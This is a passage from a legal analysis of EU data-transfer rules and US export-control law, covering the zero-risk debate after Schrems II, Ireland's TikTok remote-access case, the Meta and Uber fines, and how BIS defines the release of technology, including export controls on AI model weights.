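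Several national authorities disagreed. After *Schrems II*, the campaign group noyb filed 101 complaints, at least half of them about websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for analysing visitors. Google replied that in more than 15 years it had never received a demand from US intelligence agencies for this kind of data.

Austria's authority rejected a defence based on low risk in April 2022. It reasoned as follows:

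1. Article 44 of the GDPR requires that a transfer does not undermine the GDPR's protection, and makes no exception for small risks.
2. Other articles, such as the one on security, expressly adjust a company's duties to the risk, so the legislators would have said so if they had wanted the same for transfers.
3. What matters is whether US agencies can obtain the data, not whether they are interested in it.
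4. The final Recommendations tell exporters to check whether a problematic law applies to the transfer, not how sensitive the data is.

Norway's authority reached the same view in July 2023 in a case about the telecoms company Telenor. It held that exporters could not skip supplementary measures on the grounds that interception was unlikely or its consequences seemed small.

Christakis (2024), in *The "Zero Risk" Fallacy*, makes the most detailed case against this reading. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, wrote the study with support from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which had long argued for a risk-based approach. He points out that Article 44 is subject to the rest of the GDPR, including Article 24, which requires controllers to consider the likelihood and severity of risks. He cites Lokke Moerel's research into the drafting history, which concluded that the legislators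 meant Article 24 to cover transfers. He also quotes Kuner, who wrote that *Schrems II* calls for safeguards that work in practice, not a guarantee that nobody will ever get access.

The argument from Article 24 does not seem decisive, because that article adjusts the measures a company must take to comply with the GDPR but does not clearly lower the level of protection that a transfer must preserve. The Austrian authority's argument from silence is not decisive either, because a general rule about risk need not be repeated in every chapter.

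Christakis is more persuasive on what zero risk would require. Keeping data in Europe does not eliminate the risk, because US courts may claim jurisdiction over a European company that has only slight contact with the United States. Intelligence agencies may still try to hack a company beyond the courts' reach. A regulator could fairly answer that the transfer rules deal only with the extra exposure a transfer creates, but that means comparing risks, which is hard to do without asking how likely they are.

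The regulators have also been more flexible in practice than in some of their statements. France's authority declared in 2021 that the risk of unlawful US access to data held by US companies "must be eliminated". But Christakis recounts that in January 2024 it published a decision allowing Microsoft to host a French health research database for three years, because no provider outside the reach of foreign law could meet the project's needs in time.

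Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one: how likely the authorities are to demand the data, and how much harm it would do if they did. The final Recommendations allow evidence about the likelihood of a demand, although they set a high bar and never use a percentage. They do not let an exporter skip the measures because the data is not sensitive. On this reading, the Austrian authority was right about sensitivity but too quick to dismiss evidence about US practice. Google's record might still not have been enough, since an importer's own experience needs support from other sources.

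### What practitioners wanted

Business groups had pressed for risk to play a much larger role. Practitioners commenting on LexBlog proposed a sliding scale, with lighter measures, and perhaps no technical ones, for low-risk transfers. They also wanted to let companies reuse earlier analyses of similar transfers. A later paper by the law firms DLA Piper and Clifford Chance, described in CPO Magazine's *Risk-Based Approach to International Data Transfers*, argued that the prevailing approach was too onerous. By contrast, noyb's *Comments on EDPB Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* supported the general direction of the draft.

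The practitioners' best examples involve access within a corporate group. Christakis imagines managers at a US branch who open European colleagues' calendars to arrange a call. Their company has never received a demand for such data, but the 2020 draft would have prohibited the access because the managers have to read the entries. (The branch's access might not count as a transfer under the EDPB's later guidelines.) The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) argued more generally that a transfer to a business partner is pointless if the partner cannot read the data. It reported that more than 57 per cent of companies used standard clauses to send data to subsidiaries or close partners outside the EU that would decide for themselves how to use it.

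That figure measures how many companies the rule affects, but not the cost or accuracy of assessments. The same is true of a survey by four European business organisations, which found that 75 per cent of the companies using the clauses to send data out of Europe were European. Christakis argues that start-ups and small companies may be unable to afford the legal expertise a detailed assessment needs, and asks for simpler tools for them. The EDPB's report on the 101 complaints gives some evidence of behaviour, as it records that some websites stopped using the tools before any authority had ruled.

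The Danish data protection authority's 2022 guidance on cloud services lets exporters reduce their legal research by assuming that every foreign country involved provides inadequate protection and going straight to supplementary measures. This works well for encrypted backups, but a company whose foreign staff need readable data would still have no technical measure to adopt.

### The German courts

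Li's *Authorities to the left, German courts to the right* describes a growing split between data protection authorities and national courts. Li puts Ireland's authority at the strict end, citing its decision on staff in China accessing TikTok data. Li sees courts, particularly in Germany, as more attentive to context.

Some earlier German rulings reached a different conclusion. In December 2021 the administrative court in Wiesbaden objected to a cookie management service because it used servers belonging to Akamai, a US company. The court assumed a transfer because US law could require Akamai to produce the data, but it did not establish that any data had left the EU. In July 2022 a public procurement body in Baden-Württemberg excluded a bid from Amazon's European cloud company for similar reasons, although all the servers were in the EU. It held that the possibility of access from abroad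 counted as a transfer, whether or not anyone accessed the data. The state's data protection authority called this reasoning "legally doubtful", and the appeal court in Karlsruhe overturned the decision that September.

These cases were about whether a transfer had happened, not how much risk a transfer may carry, but the answer to the first question affects the standard for the second. The EDPB later confirmed that hiring such a subsidiary is not a transfer, so possible demands for data from its US parent fall under the GDPR's general rules on choosing a processor and keeping data secure. Christakis reads those rules as risk-based, and even the Austrian authority accepted that the security article is. By contrast, a support contractor who logs in from abroad falls under the transfer rules and the stricter reading of them, even if a demand for the data is less likely in the contractor's country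 than in the US.

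## How the remote-access rule has been enforced

Ireland's case against TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, is the fullest test of the remote-access rule so far. TikTok stored European users' data on servers outside China but let staff in China access it remotely. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers. A court ruling in June 2026 left TikTok free to continue the transfers, and it had not paid the fine by September 2026.

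### Servers in Singapore, staff in China

TikTok runs its European business from Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is its lead supervisor in the EU. According to *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the case began when the DPC learned through its ordinary dealings with TikTok that employees in China were accessing data remotely. The DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative on 14 September 2021.

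The servers were in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia. According to *International data transfers* (2026), an analysis of the decision by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, staff of ByteDance companies in China used the data for content delivery, security, research, analytics, payments, customer and technical support, and content moderation. They needed access to run the app day to day. The data included users' locations, financial details and private messages, some of which could reveal information such as their health or religion.

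In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025), his first judgment in TikTok's appeal to the Irish High Court, Mulcahy put the app's monthly users in Europe at 159 million. The Data Protection Commission's finding covered transfers between 29 July 2020 and 17 May 2023.

Neither side argued much about whether this remote access was a transfer. TikTok had signed standard contractual clauses with the Chinese companies, which it would have had no reason to do if the access were not a transfer. When the appeal opened in March 2026, The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (2026) reported that both sides accepted that staff in China could reach some of the data remotely. They disagreed about the next stages of the EDPB's procedure, in which an exporter assesses the foreign law and adds any missing protection.

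### What TikTok's assessments left out

TikTok had written transfer impact assessments with the help of a leading Chinese law firm. According to the headings in the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), the assessments covered China's privacy law, the authorities' powers to obtain data, the supervision of those authorities, rights of redress and international treaties.

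The assessments also made a large concession. They accepted that Chinese law and practice differed from EU standards, particularly on surveillance and national security, and they named the Anti-Terrorism Law, the Counter-Espionage Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law. If those laws applied to the European data, TikTok's own assessments suggested a serious problem. TikTok therefore relied on an argument that they did not apply:

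1. Under a principle of territoriality in Chinese law, the authorities cannot lawfully make people in China hand over data that is not stored there.
2. TikTok stored the European data outside China, and staff in China only accessed it remotely.
3. So the problematic laws could not reach the data or stop the Chinese companies from honouring the standard clauses.

Data on a server in Singapore is also in China while an engineer in China is working on it. The DPC found that TikTok had not addressed the possibility that Chinese authorities would obtain the data during that time, even though staff in China were constantly opening European data.

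The DPC found that, because TikTok had assumed the laws did not apply, it had not examined them in enough detail to judge how well the data was protected in China. TikTok therefore could not show that the protection was essentially equivalent to the EU's. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China* quotes the DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, as saying that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection.

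The DPC could reach this finding without establishing that the Chinese government had obtained anything. TikTok maintained that no Chinese authority had ever asked for European users' data, and it publishes a report on government requests every six months. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* says TikTok also submitted reports from Chinese law professors supporting its territoriality argument. The professors may be right about Chinese law, but the DPC objected that TikTok had not shown how that principle would protect data already on a device in China.

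TikTok also tried to rely on the exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR, including the one for transfers necessary for a contract. The DPC replied that those exceptions cover only occasional transfers, whereas TikTok's were systematic, repetitive and continuous. The same reasoning would seem to rule out the exceptions for most support desks and engineering teams.

### Why encryption did not help

The DPC reviewed TikTok's technical measures, including entry controls, encryption, access controls and network security, along with the agreements between the group's companies and TikTok's internal rules for handling law enforcement requests. According to Simmons & Simmons, the DPC found that the measures were general security against unauthorised access and could not prevent access that the problematic Chinese laws made possible.

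Encryption and access controls keep out thieves and unauthorized colleagues, but the system is designed to decrypt the data for an engineer who has permission to use it. An official with a legal order could ask that engineer to open a record, and the security measures would allow it.

This is the EDPB's case of shared business purposes, for which it could not think of an effective technical measure. A company can still limit the damage by giving staff abroad fewer records or by replacing the details that identify people. TikTok says it has done much of this under Project Clover, a €12 billion security programme introduced from 2023. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported TikTok's complaint that the DPC had not fully considered these measures, which include independent monitoring of remote access. The programme came too late to affect the finding about earlier transfers, but was more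 relevant to whether TikTok had to stop ongoing transfers.

### Seeing and copying

Because of the territoriality argument, the DPC and later the High Court had to consider where data is while somebody looks at it. When an engineer in Beijing opens a record over a network, the laptop must receive the record before displaying it. The laptop keeps the data in RAM, its short-term working memory, and a program may keep another temporary copy, or cache, to avoid fetching the data again. Remote-desktop software can send pictures of a distant computer's screen instead of the record itself, but the laptop then has a readable picture of the record in its memory.

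In the podcast episode *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, Bateman says the High Court ruled in June 2026 that data is processed in China when an engineer's laptop in Beijing briefly loads it into RAM, and that TikTok was wrong not to assess the risk from such local copies. Afriwise's *Irish High Court TikTok Ruling 2026* (2026) similarly reports that engineers were processing readable data on devices in China and that Chinese surveillance law therefore applied to it. Afriwise is the less reliable of the two, because it reports that the court upheld the order to suspend the transfers, when the court set that order aside. Neither account quotes the judge on local copies, so his reasoning may be narrower than they suggest.

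If these accounts are right, the temporary copy helps to explain how Chinese law might reach data on a server in Singapore. TikTok's use of the standard clauses had already largely settled whether there was a transfer. The case therefore does not seem to change the EDPB's test, which is whether the exporter made data available, not whether a copy reached the other country.

For personal data the two tests usually give the same answer, because a device must briefly hold a record to display it. They give different answers if nobody logs in. A foreign contractor with an unused account has no local copy of any data, so the TikTok case offers little help with the EDPB's hardest example of making data available. The tests also give different answers when someone can use something remotely without receiving it. An engineer can run an AI model on a remote server and get the answers on a laptop without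 the model's weights ever entering the laptop's memory.

### The fines, the orders and a late disclosure

The DPC sent its draft decision to the other European data protection authorities on 21 February 2025. The Dutch, French and German authorities commented, and none objected. In its final decision, dated 30 April, the DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users about them properly. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China as a destination, but the December 2022 version did.

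In setting the fines, the DPC gave weight to the scale and length of the transfers and the sensitivity of the data. It considered TikTok highly negligent, despite the assessments and the outside lawyers. But it treated the cost of complying with its orders as a moderate reason to lower the fine.

The DPC ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and gave it six months to comply. According to a headline in The Irish Times, the High Court heard that the orders would cost TikTok $3 billion. That is several times the DPC's fine.

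Shortly before the decision, TikTok told the DPC that part of its evidence had been wrong. In February 2025, TikTok had discovered that servers in China had stored a limited amount of European data. The DPC had spent more than three years examining remote access on the assumption that no such storage existed, and its decision still rested on that assumption. In July 2025, the DPC opened a second inquiry, into the storage. In February 2026, The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* still listed TikTok among the companies with open inquiries.

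The disclosure damages TikTok's position more than the small amount of data would suggest, because the territoriality argument depended on the data being stored elsewhere, and some of it was not. The disclosure also shows how much the DPC relied on TikTok to say where the data was. An order that allows viewing but forbids storage would be hard to enforce if the company itself could overlook a breach for years.

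### TikTok keeps its access

Under Irish law, TikTok's appeal automatically suspended the fines, but TikTok had to ask the High Court to suspend the orders while it decided the appeal. Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy agreed on 13 November 2025, subject to conditions. He considered the evidence of TikTok's losses robust but said "the possibility of harm to fundamental rights is far from certain", according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

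The DPC had not helped its case by giving TikTok six months to comply, which PPC Land took as a sign that regulators did not see an emergency. The finding also concerned transfers up to May 2023, before TikTok had introduced most of Project Clover, so the risk might since have fallen. The DPC could have answered that TikTok stood to lose only money, while a foreign government's access to data could not be undone. But it had no evidence that China had read any of the data, so a court would be weighing a definite loss to TikTok against an uncertain harm.

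The DPC appealed, and on 30 April 2026, exactly a year after the DPC's decision, the Supreme Court left the stay in place. The High Court had already heard TikTok's main appeal and was expected to rule soon, so keeping the stay would mean only a short delay. Hogan (2026), in *TikTok Technology Limited & Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, agreed with the leading judgment of Mr Justice Murray, and the other three judges agreed with both.

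The DPC lost, and TikTok kept its access during the appeal. But Murray set out a seven-step test for future cases and said that a stay of this kind should be a "wholly exceptional" remedy, according to Byrne Wallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial*. Another company may therefore find it harder to keep its access while it appeals.

### The judgment of June 2026

Mulcahy (2026) decided the main appeal in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* on 3 June, rejecting most of TikTok's 11 grounds.

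TikTok had argued that *Schrems II* only required a company to satisfy itself that protection abroad was adequate. Mulcahy thought this would be unworkable. He read the judgment together with the GDPR's accountability principle and Article 24, under which a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. (Christakis relies on the same article to argue that companies may consider how likely a risk is.) If the law requires a prior assessment, Mulcahy wrote, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". A regulator may therefore check whether the assessment proves what the company says it does.

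He also held that the DPC did not have to investigate Chinese law, and that finding a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough. This makes enforcement much more practical, because a data protection authority has no special knowledge of Chinese security law and may struggle to find out how officials apply it. But it also means a case can end without anyone establishing how dangerous the transfer was. After nearly five years of proceedings, there is still no finding on whether the Chinese authorities could lawfully have demanded the data on an engineer's screen.

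TikTok's challenge to the orders was more successful. Mulcahy found that the DPC had made two mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and it had given no basis for concluding that Project Clover's pseudonymisation and privacy measures did not justify a different approach.

The mistakes did not affect the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but they might have affected the DPC's corrective orders. Mulcahy therefore set those orders aside and sent the question of what to order back to the DPC. He did not hold that Project Clover makes access from China lawful. The DPC may reach the same conclusion as long as it considers the missing evidence and gives its reasons.

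Accounts of the outcome differ on the fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, wrote that the court upheld the €530 million fine. McCann FitzGerald's briefing, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, is more exact, explaining that the court upheld the DPC's right to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment. Mulcahy (2026) delivered that judgment on 30 June in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner*. The DPC had treated the cost of its orders as a reason for a lower fine, so setting the orders aside may have complicated the calculation.

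TikTok did not pay that summer, whatever the final amount was. In September, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total the DPC had ever collected from all companies at barely €20 million.

*Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures* (Newman, 2026) reported that TikTok could also keep sending European data to China while the DPC reconsidered. At the end of June, the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions, according to *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (The News International, 2026). Although the court upheld the findings against TikTok, the company keeps its access until the DPC makes a new order.

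### Meta and Uber

Discussions of TikTok's fine often mention two other large fines for transfers, but both concern data that companies sent to the United States and stored there. They are evidence of how Europe enforces its transfer rules in general, but only indirect evidence of how it treats remote access.

The Meta case began with Maximillian Schrems's 2013 complaint about Facebook. In August 2020, a month after *Schrems II*, the DPC opened the inquiry that led to the fine. In May 2023 it ordered Meta to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States and fined it €1.2 billion, which The Star's *Dominance, data, disinformation* (2023) called a record. The DPC had not wanted to impose a fine, but other national authorities objected and the EDPB required one. TikTok's case caused no such dispute, which suggests that the authorities had moved closer to agreement by then.

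Meta had several months to stop the transfers. In July 2023, before the deadline, the European Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for American companies that join the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a lawful way to continue. The fine remained, and Meta challenged it in court.

Meta did not pay quickly. The Journal (2024) reported that the DPC had collected only €815,000 of its 2023 fines, which included Meta's. RTÉ gave the same figure when it later reviewed six years of fines, and the total of €20 million collected as of September 2026 cannot include a payment of €1.2 billion. But Meta expects that it may have to pay. According to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026), its Irish company has reserved €4 billion for data protection fines in general.

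Uber's case started with a complaint by drivers in France, which went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The company sent its American parent drivers' data, including location data, identity documents and, for some drivers, criminal or medical records. Uber stopped using the standard contractual clauses in August 2021, and the authority found that Uber had no adequate replacement for more than two years. The authority announced a €290 million fine in August 2024, which Uber said it would contest.

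Uber's confusion was partly excusable because the clauses were not written for an importer that already has to follow the GDPR. Industry groups had complained about this overlap when the EDPB drafted its guidelines. Uber's breach ended in late 2023, when it too began to use the Data Privacy Framework.

| | TikTok | Meta | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data went | China, by remote access | United States, for storage | United States, for storage |
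| When it began | By July 2020 | By June 2013 | Without the clauses from August 2021 |
| What led to the inquiry | The DPC's dealings with TikTok | A user's complaint | A complaint by drivers |
| Inquiry opened | September 2021 | August 2020 | After the drivers' complaint |
| Decision | April 2025 | May 2023 | August 2024 (announced) |
| Fine | €530 million | €1.2 billion | €290 million |
| Paid? | Not by September 2026 | Not by September 2026 | Unclear; Uber said it would contest it |
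| Did the access or transfers stop? | No | No; a new adequacy decision covered them | No; the same decision covered them |

The last row is probably the most informative. Regulators could establish that a company had broken the rules, but their orders did not end the flow of data in any of the three cases. Meta and Uber became compliant largely because the Commission changed the legal status of the destination, and the courts have so far protected TikTok's access.

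### Detection

No authority discovered any of these transfers by monitoring network traffic. Schrems and the French drivers complained, and the DPC learned of TikTok's remote access through its dealings with the company. TikTok then had to tell the DPC about the storage in China as well.

This is less of a concern for large consumer platforms, which have millions of users who can complain, a regulator that regularly questions them and a duty to describe transfers in their privacy policies. The smaller of TikTok's two fines shows that the privacy-policy duty has some force, since Mulcahy confirmed that a company must name the countries its data goes to. Outsiders are much less likely to notice a contractor with a login to a private company's server, and a regulator may never hear of the arrangement if neither company reports it.

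Violations of the remote-access rule are also harder to detect than violations of a rule about files would be. Moving a large file leaves a trace in network traffic, but a prohibited login can look like any other session, and checking only the servers' location won't reveal it. The regulator needs the company's records of who has accounts, where those people work and what they opened. These records can be very good, but in all three cases they belonged to the company under investigation.

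### Speed

The DPC took three years and seven months to reach a decision after opening the TikTok inquiry. The main judgment on appeal came 13 months later. By then, almost six years had passed since the start of the period the DPC had examined, and the DPC again had to decide what TikTok must do. The Meta inquiry took less than three years, but the fine came almost ten years after Schrems's complaint.

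Some of this delay comes from protections that most people would want. The DPC gave TikTok a preliminary draft and considered its reply, then consulted every other data protection authority in the EEA. A more hurried regulator would probably have had even more trouble in court, since the DPC lost its orders in the June 2026 judgment for refusing to look at one more expert opinion and explaining too little.

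The delay also matters less when a breach is ongoing. Staff in China open new records every day, so an order in the sixth year would still protect the records they would have opened in the seventh. A late order is far less useful against someone who needs access only once.

### Deterrence

The unpaid fines are the obvious reason to doubt that the rule deters anyone. By September 2026 the Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, including those unrelated to transfers, and had collected less than 0.5 per cent of that. *Fines*, its public list of penalties, includes four from 2025. Only one is marked as collected, a €125,000 fine on a public education board in Dublin. TikTok's fine is listed as pending appeal.

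Most unpaid fines in Ireland are still awaiting confirmation by a court. The DPC cannot collect them until then, and a company with a large fine has every reason to appeal first. Meta's reserve of €4 billion suggests that it takes the fines seriously even while it contests them. The fines still deter companies, but less than they would if payment were not delayed, possibly by several years.

Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* asks whether big companies worry more about their reputation or share price than about the fines. TikTok's behaviour points to another possible worry, losing the access. It started to introduce Project Clover in 2023, during the inquiry and about two years before the DPC fined it for the transfers. TikTok puts the project's cost at €12 billion, more than 20 times the fine. It also faced political suspicion about its Chinese owner in those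 years, so nobody can say how much of the money it spent because of the GDPR, but the prospect of a suspension order probably played some part.

The websites that dropped Google Analytics and similar tools after noyb's complaints could replace them in an afternoon, while TikTok would have to reorganise its engineering staff to comply. A threat of enforcement may work best where complying is easy, which would limit its value against companies that depend on foreign engineers.

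Three cases cannot show how often companies break the rule. Regulators pursued large platforms that had come to their attention. The record leaves out companies that quietly moved support work back to Europe and companies that gave foreign contractors access without telling anyone, and either group could be much larger than the other.

The cases also don't test how the rule applies to an outside contractor who logs in for ten minutes, or to an account that nobody uses. All three involved transfers within a corporate group that went on for years and covered either enormous numbers of records or very sensitive ones. A regulator might treat the lesser kinds of access as a breach, ignore them or ask only for better security, and the TikTok judgments would support more than one of those choices.

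## How export-control law defines the release of technology

A 2001 version of the US export regulations, preserved on cr.yp.to, already listed a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment as a way of releasing technology for export, long before European regulators wrote their guidance on remote access. The definition has since narrowed and now depends on what the person learned, so a login that nobody uses is not a release.

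### Export, release and deemed export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out what it controls in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which contains the current definitions. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and "technology" means roughly the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item. They apply to everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world, but a company needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one.

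Apart from some special rules for spacecraft, an export is either sending or taking an item out of the country by any means, including over a network, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is called a deemed export. It counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a company that lets a Brazilian engineer in Seattle read controlled chip designs has exported them to Brazil. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a category that includes refugees.

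A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares such material with a foreign person in conversation or in writing. The same definition applies abroad, so a French company that shows American technology to a Brazilian employee may be making a "deemed reexport" to Brazil.

Deemed exports cover source code, which is the program as programmers write it, but not object code, which is the compiled version that a computer runs. A foreign employee in Seattle can therefore use a controlled program in compiled form without causing a deemed export, but sending the same program to Brazil is still an export. The law probably makes this distinction because people can learn how a program works by reading its source code but can learn very little by reading its object code. Model weights are like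 object code in that people can learn very little about how a model works by reading them.

### A brief look and an unused login

BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect that September, changed the definition of release. It dropped the old wording about inspecting equipment and facilities, because a visitor can look at a machine without learning how to build one. Under the new wording, an inspection is a release only if it reveals technology. BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily enough, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing.

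Three commenters on the draft asked BIS to make this plainer in the regulation, for instance by saying that an inspection must "actually" reveal technology. BIS declined, saying that the intent was clear and extra words would only complicate the text. The statement about potential access therefore appears only in BIS's explanation of the rule. It is good evidence of what BIS meant in 2016, but BIS could change its position more easily than if the statement were in the regulation.

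Suppose the Indian contractor who logged in to a developer's server in Ireland had found American weights on it. The contractor saw only file names and error messages, which reveal no controlled technology, so there was no release. Copying the weights to India would have been a reexport, because the regulations cover sending an American item from one foreign country to another. Running the model on the Irish server and taking away only the answers is harder to classify, because the weights would not have moved and the contractor would not have inspected them in any ordinary sense.

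### Encrypted files

The 2016 rule also dealt with companies that store controlled files in the cloud. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is not classified.
2. It stays encrypted from the sender to the recipient, and nobody else gets the means to decrypt it.
3. The encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective.
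4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a company can keep an encrypted backup abroad. Companies may also decrypt and re-encrypt a file within their own systems, as long as they do so inside one country and no outsider can read it. BIS first proposed a stricter rule that only the final recipient could decrypt the file, but commenters pointed out that ordinary corporate networks decrypt data several times on the way.

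The EDPB would call the same backup a transfer with an effective safeguard. The practical result is often similar, but the European exporter still needs a legal basis, while the American company doesn't need a license. The US exclusion would suit a stored backup of model weights better than a working copy that serves customers.

### Passwords and keys

In its 2015 draft, BIS proposed to treat giving someone a decryption key as an export in itself. Commenters worried that this would make the keys themselves controlled items and cause trouble for companies that store and send them separately from the data. BIS adopted two narrower provisions instead.

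Under one of them, anyone who uses a password or key to release technology needs the same authorisation as for exporting it to the recipient. This applies even if they release the technology to themselves or did not know it was controlled. In an example from BIS, a hacker who breaks into a database is responsible for the release, and the company that put the technology there is responsible only if it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen.

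Under the other provision, a person who hands over a password needs authorisation if they know that doing so will lead to an unauthorised release. In these regulations "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company that gave a foreign engineer the password to a library of controlled designs could not claim that it never expected the engineer to read them. BIS originally referred to acts that "cause or permit" a release, but changed this to "result in" after five commenters objected that an export should occur only when something is actually exported.

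These provisions bring the US rule closer to the EU one than the statement about potential access suggests. If a company creates an account so that a foreign firm can read controlled technology, it needs the licence beforehand, much as an EU exporter needs its safeguards beforehand. The two rules differ more when the account has another purpose. A contractor given an administrator's password for routine repairs may be able to copy a model's weights, even though the developer has no reason to think the contractor will. The EDPB's examples suggest that creating such an account for personal data is already a transfer. Under the US rule, no release has occurred until the contractor copies the file, and by then the developer can't get it back.

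In December 2024 BIS added a paragraph on software licence keys, which unlock a program for a paying user. A key falls into the same category as its program, so if sending the program to a customer requires an export licence, sending the key does too. BIS does not say there whether a password to a program on someone else's server counts as such a key.

### Software that stays on the server

BIS answered much of the question about remote use in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to company inquiries. In January 2009 it advised that selling computing power over a network is not an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. If a customer uses the service to send controlled data abroad, the customer is normally the exporter. The provider would still need to follow export rules if it sent the customer a controlled program for connecting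 to the service.

In its January 2011 opinion, BIS told a cloud company that it did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign administrators, who might see customers' controlled files while maintaining the system. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of that data and so could not be making a deemed export of it. This reasoning protects a cloud company that hosts someone else's model, but it does not obviously help a developer whose own administrators are foreign.

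In November 2014 BIS applied the same approach to software as a service, where customers use a program on the seller's computers. Letting people abroad use the program this way did not count as exporting it if they could not download it.

In the 2016 rule, BIS made the same point in general terms, telling two commenters that the regulations do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One restricts what Americans may do to support missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The other forbids servicing an item that somebody has exported, or is about to export, illegally.

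Together the opinions make a fairly strong case that selling access to a model through an API is not an export of the model. But BIS wrote them in reply to particular companies about particular facts, and never turned them into a regulation. The list of activities that are not exports includes launching a rocket and sending encrypted files, but it doesn't include letting someone use software remotely. That left BIS some room to take a different view, as it did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

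### Nationality and organisation

The table compares the US rule for controlled technology with the EU rule for personal data.

| Situation | Is it a transfer under the GDPR? | Is it an export under the US rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign contractor has a login and never uses it | Probably | No, unless the exporter sent something else |
| A foreign employee reads a file at the head office | No | Yes, a deemed export |
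| An employee on a trip abroad opens a file over the network | No | Yes, unless the encryption exclusion applies |
| A company keeps an encrypted backup abroad and the keys at home | Yes, with encryption as the safeguard | No, if it meets the conditions |
| Someone posts a file on a public website | No, at least in a case like Lindqvist's | Generally no, because published technology is outside the regulations |

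Under US export-control law, whether access counts as an export depends on what someone revealed and the nationality of the person who saw it. Under the GDPR, whether access counts as a transfer depends on which organisation can reach the data and which country that organisation is in. An Indian citizen working for a company in Dublin can read its customer records without any transfer to India. If the same person worked in Seattle and read controlled designs, the company would have exported the designs to India.

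Each approach fits its own purpose reasonably well. The GDPR's transfer rules rely on contracts between organisations, so a person's employer matters more than their nationality. Export control is about know-how, and an engineer who has learned how to make an advanced chip can take that knowledge home. Nationality is a rough guide to where the knowledge will end up, but using it misses Americans who move to China and burdens many foreign engineers who will never leave the United States.

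This reasoning works badly for model weights because the risk comes from copying or running them, and "reveal" does not describe either act very well. An American with permission to copy the weights could do far more damage than a foreign employee who only looks at them.

The US regulations are clearer about contract workers than the EDPB's guidelines are. Some exclusions from the deemed-reexport rule apply only to a company's permanent and regular employees. BIS counts a contract worker as a permanent and regular employee if the worker has a long-term relationship with the company, works for it full-time and exclusively, follows its directions and signs a non-disclosure certification. The worker can be at a remote site. CEDPO had asked the EDPB how to treat such workers but did not get a rule like this.

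US law also has a rule similar to the EU's "making available", but only for certain encryption software. Posting that software where people abroad can download it is an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions, such as checking the network addresses of those who request it. So American officials have regulated even the opportunity to take a copy when they thought the item was sensitive enough.

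### Category 4E091

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the only US export-control category written for model weights. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule mostly covered AI chips, but its category 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

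Category 4E091 left out some powerful models:

- Models with published weights were exempt, because BIS thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.
- People could train a published model further without bringing it under the control, up to 25 per cent of the original computation or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whichever was higher.
- Unpublished models were exempt if they were weaker than the best published one, since nobody would bother to steal them.

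All other weights needed a licence for export to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refusal for the rest. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or those 18 places keep weights in most other countries without applying for a licence, if they followed certain security measures. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States on controlled chips. BIS justified this strictness by pointing out that weights are easy to copy, so a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently.

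BIS placed weights in the technology group of its control list, so showing them to a foreign employee could have been a deemed export. But it waived the licence requirement for people employed by companies based in the United States or the 18 allied places. Without the waiver, an American AI company would have needed licences for many of its researchers. The waiver did not cover, for example, an employee of an Indian maintenance firm, so the ordinary definitions of export and release would have applied to that person.

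The rule placed "no new restrictions" on APIs. BIS said its strategy focused on where the weights were physically located, so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models. The EDPB takes almost the opposite approach, which depends on access regardless of where the server is.

### Eighteen months unenforced

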